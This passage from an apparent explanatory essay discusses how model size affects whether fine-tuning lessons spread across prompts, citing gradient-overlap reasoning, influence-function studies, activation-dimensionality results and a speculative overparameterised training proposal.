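A single network can share some of what it learns across prompts and keep the rest separate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gradients of two unrelated prompts each have 4% of their squared length along one shared direction, such as the assistant's persona, and that the rest is random. Their cosine is then 0.04, plus or minus a chance overlap of about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The chance overlap is around 0.1 with 100 dimensions, which is enough to hide the shared 0.04, but only around 0.01 with 10,000. The larger network therefore has less accidental interference between unrelated prompts, while changes to the persona spread as far as before.

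If manner depends mostly on shared directions and facts mostly on separate ones, a larger model could change its manner everywhere after thirty examples and still fail to reverse a fact about Daphne Barrington. But extra dimensions would only make the persona's effect cleaner. The effect would become stronger only if the shared part grew beyond 4%.

Some of the influence results fit this division. In the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues found that influence on simple facts and famous quotations was concentrated in the upper layers. Influence on role-play was mostly in the middle layers, where the most abstract connections also appeared.

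They also tested an invented fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Reworded versions kept their influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the sentence had about as much influence as the name alone, which is consistent with the reversal curse. In a similar comparison with George Washington, the influential passages varied more in wording for larger models, but they still had to mention the presidency before the name.

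The effect of size may also depend on the subject a model is reasoning about. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) compared Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as they wrote out their reasoning. For legal problems, the number of dimensions needed to describe 95% of the variation in their internal activity fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. It barely changed in science (237 and 235) and stayed at 501 in mathematics. The two models come from different releases, and fewer dimensions don't necessarily mean that a lesson would spread further. Still, the result suggests that representations may not become more shared in every field as models grow.

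The division between manners and facts remains a hypothesis, because none of these studies measured the overlap between gradients for both kinds of lesson in models of different sizes.

### More parameters than the data require

Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, proposes training an extremely overparameterised network, meaning one with many more weights than it needs to fit its training data. It would be trained at a very high learning rate on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset. An overparameterised network could simply memorise every example, but Gwern expects this combination to stop it from memorising much. The network would perform badly for most of its training, then settle on a solution that generalises far better than those of current models.

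Gwern labels the idea speculative, rates it "unlikely", and suggests testing it by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps. It also seems to conflict with the idea of separate storage in *Guardian Angels*. The two ideas could both be true if the training method determines what the extra weights do, with ordinary training using them for separate storage and the proposed method using them for general rules.

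*The Importance of Being Lazy* offers some support for the idea that the style of training matters. It found that the relation between size and forgetting depends heavily on whether training changes a network's features or leaves them almost fixed. But Gwern's proposal is about training a network from the start. Developers usually fine-tune at low learning rates, and they start with a model whose features come from conventional pretraining. So even if the proposal is right, it can't explain broad changes in the large models people use today.
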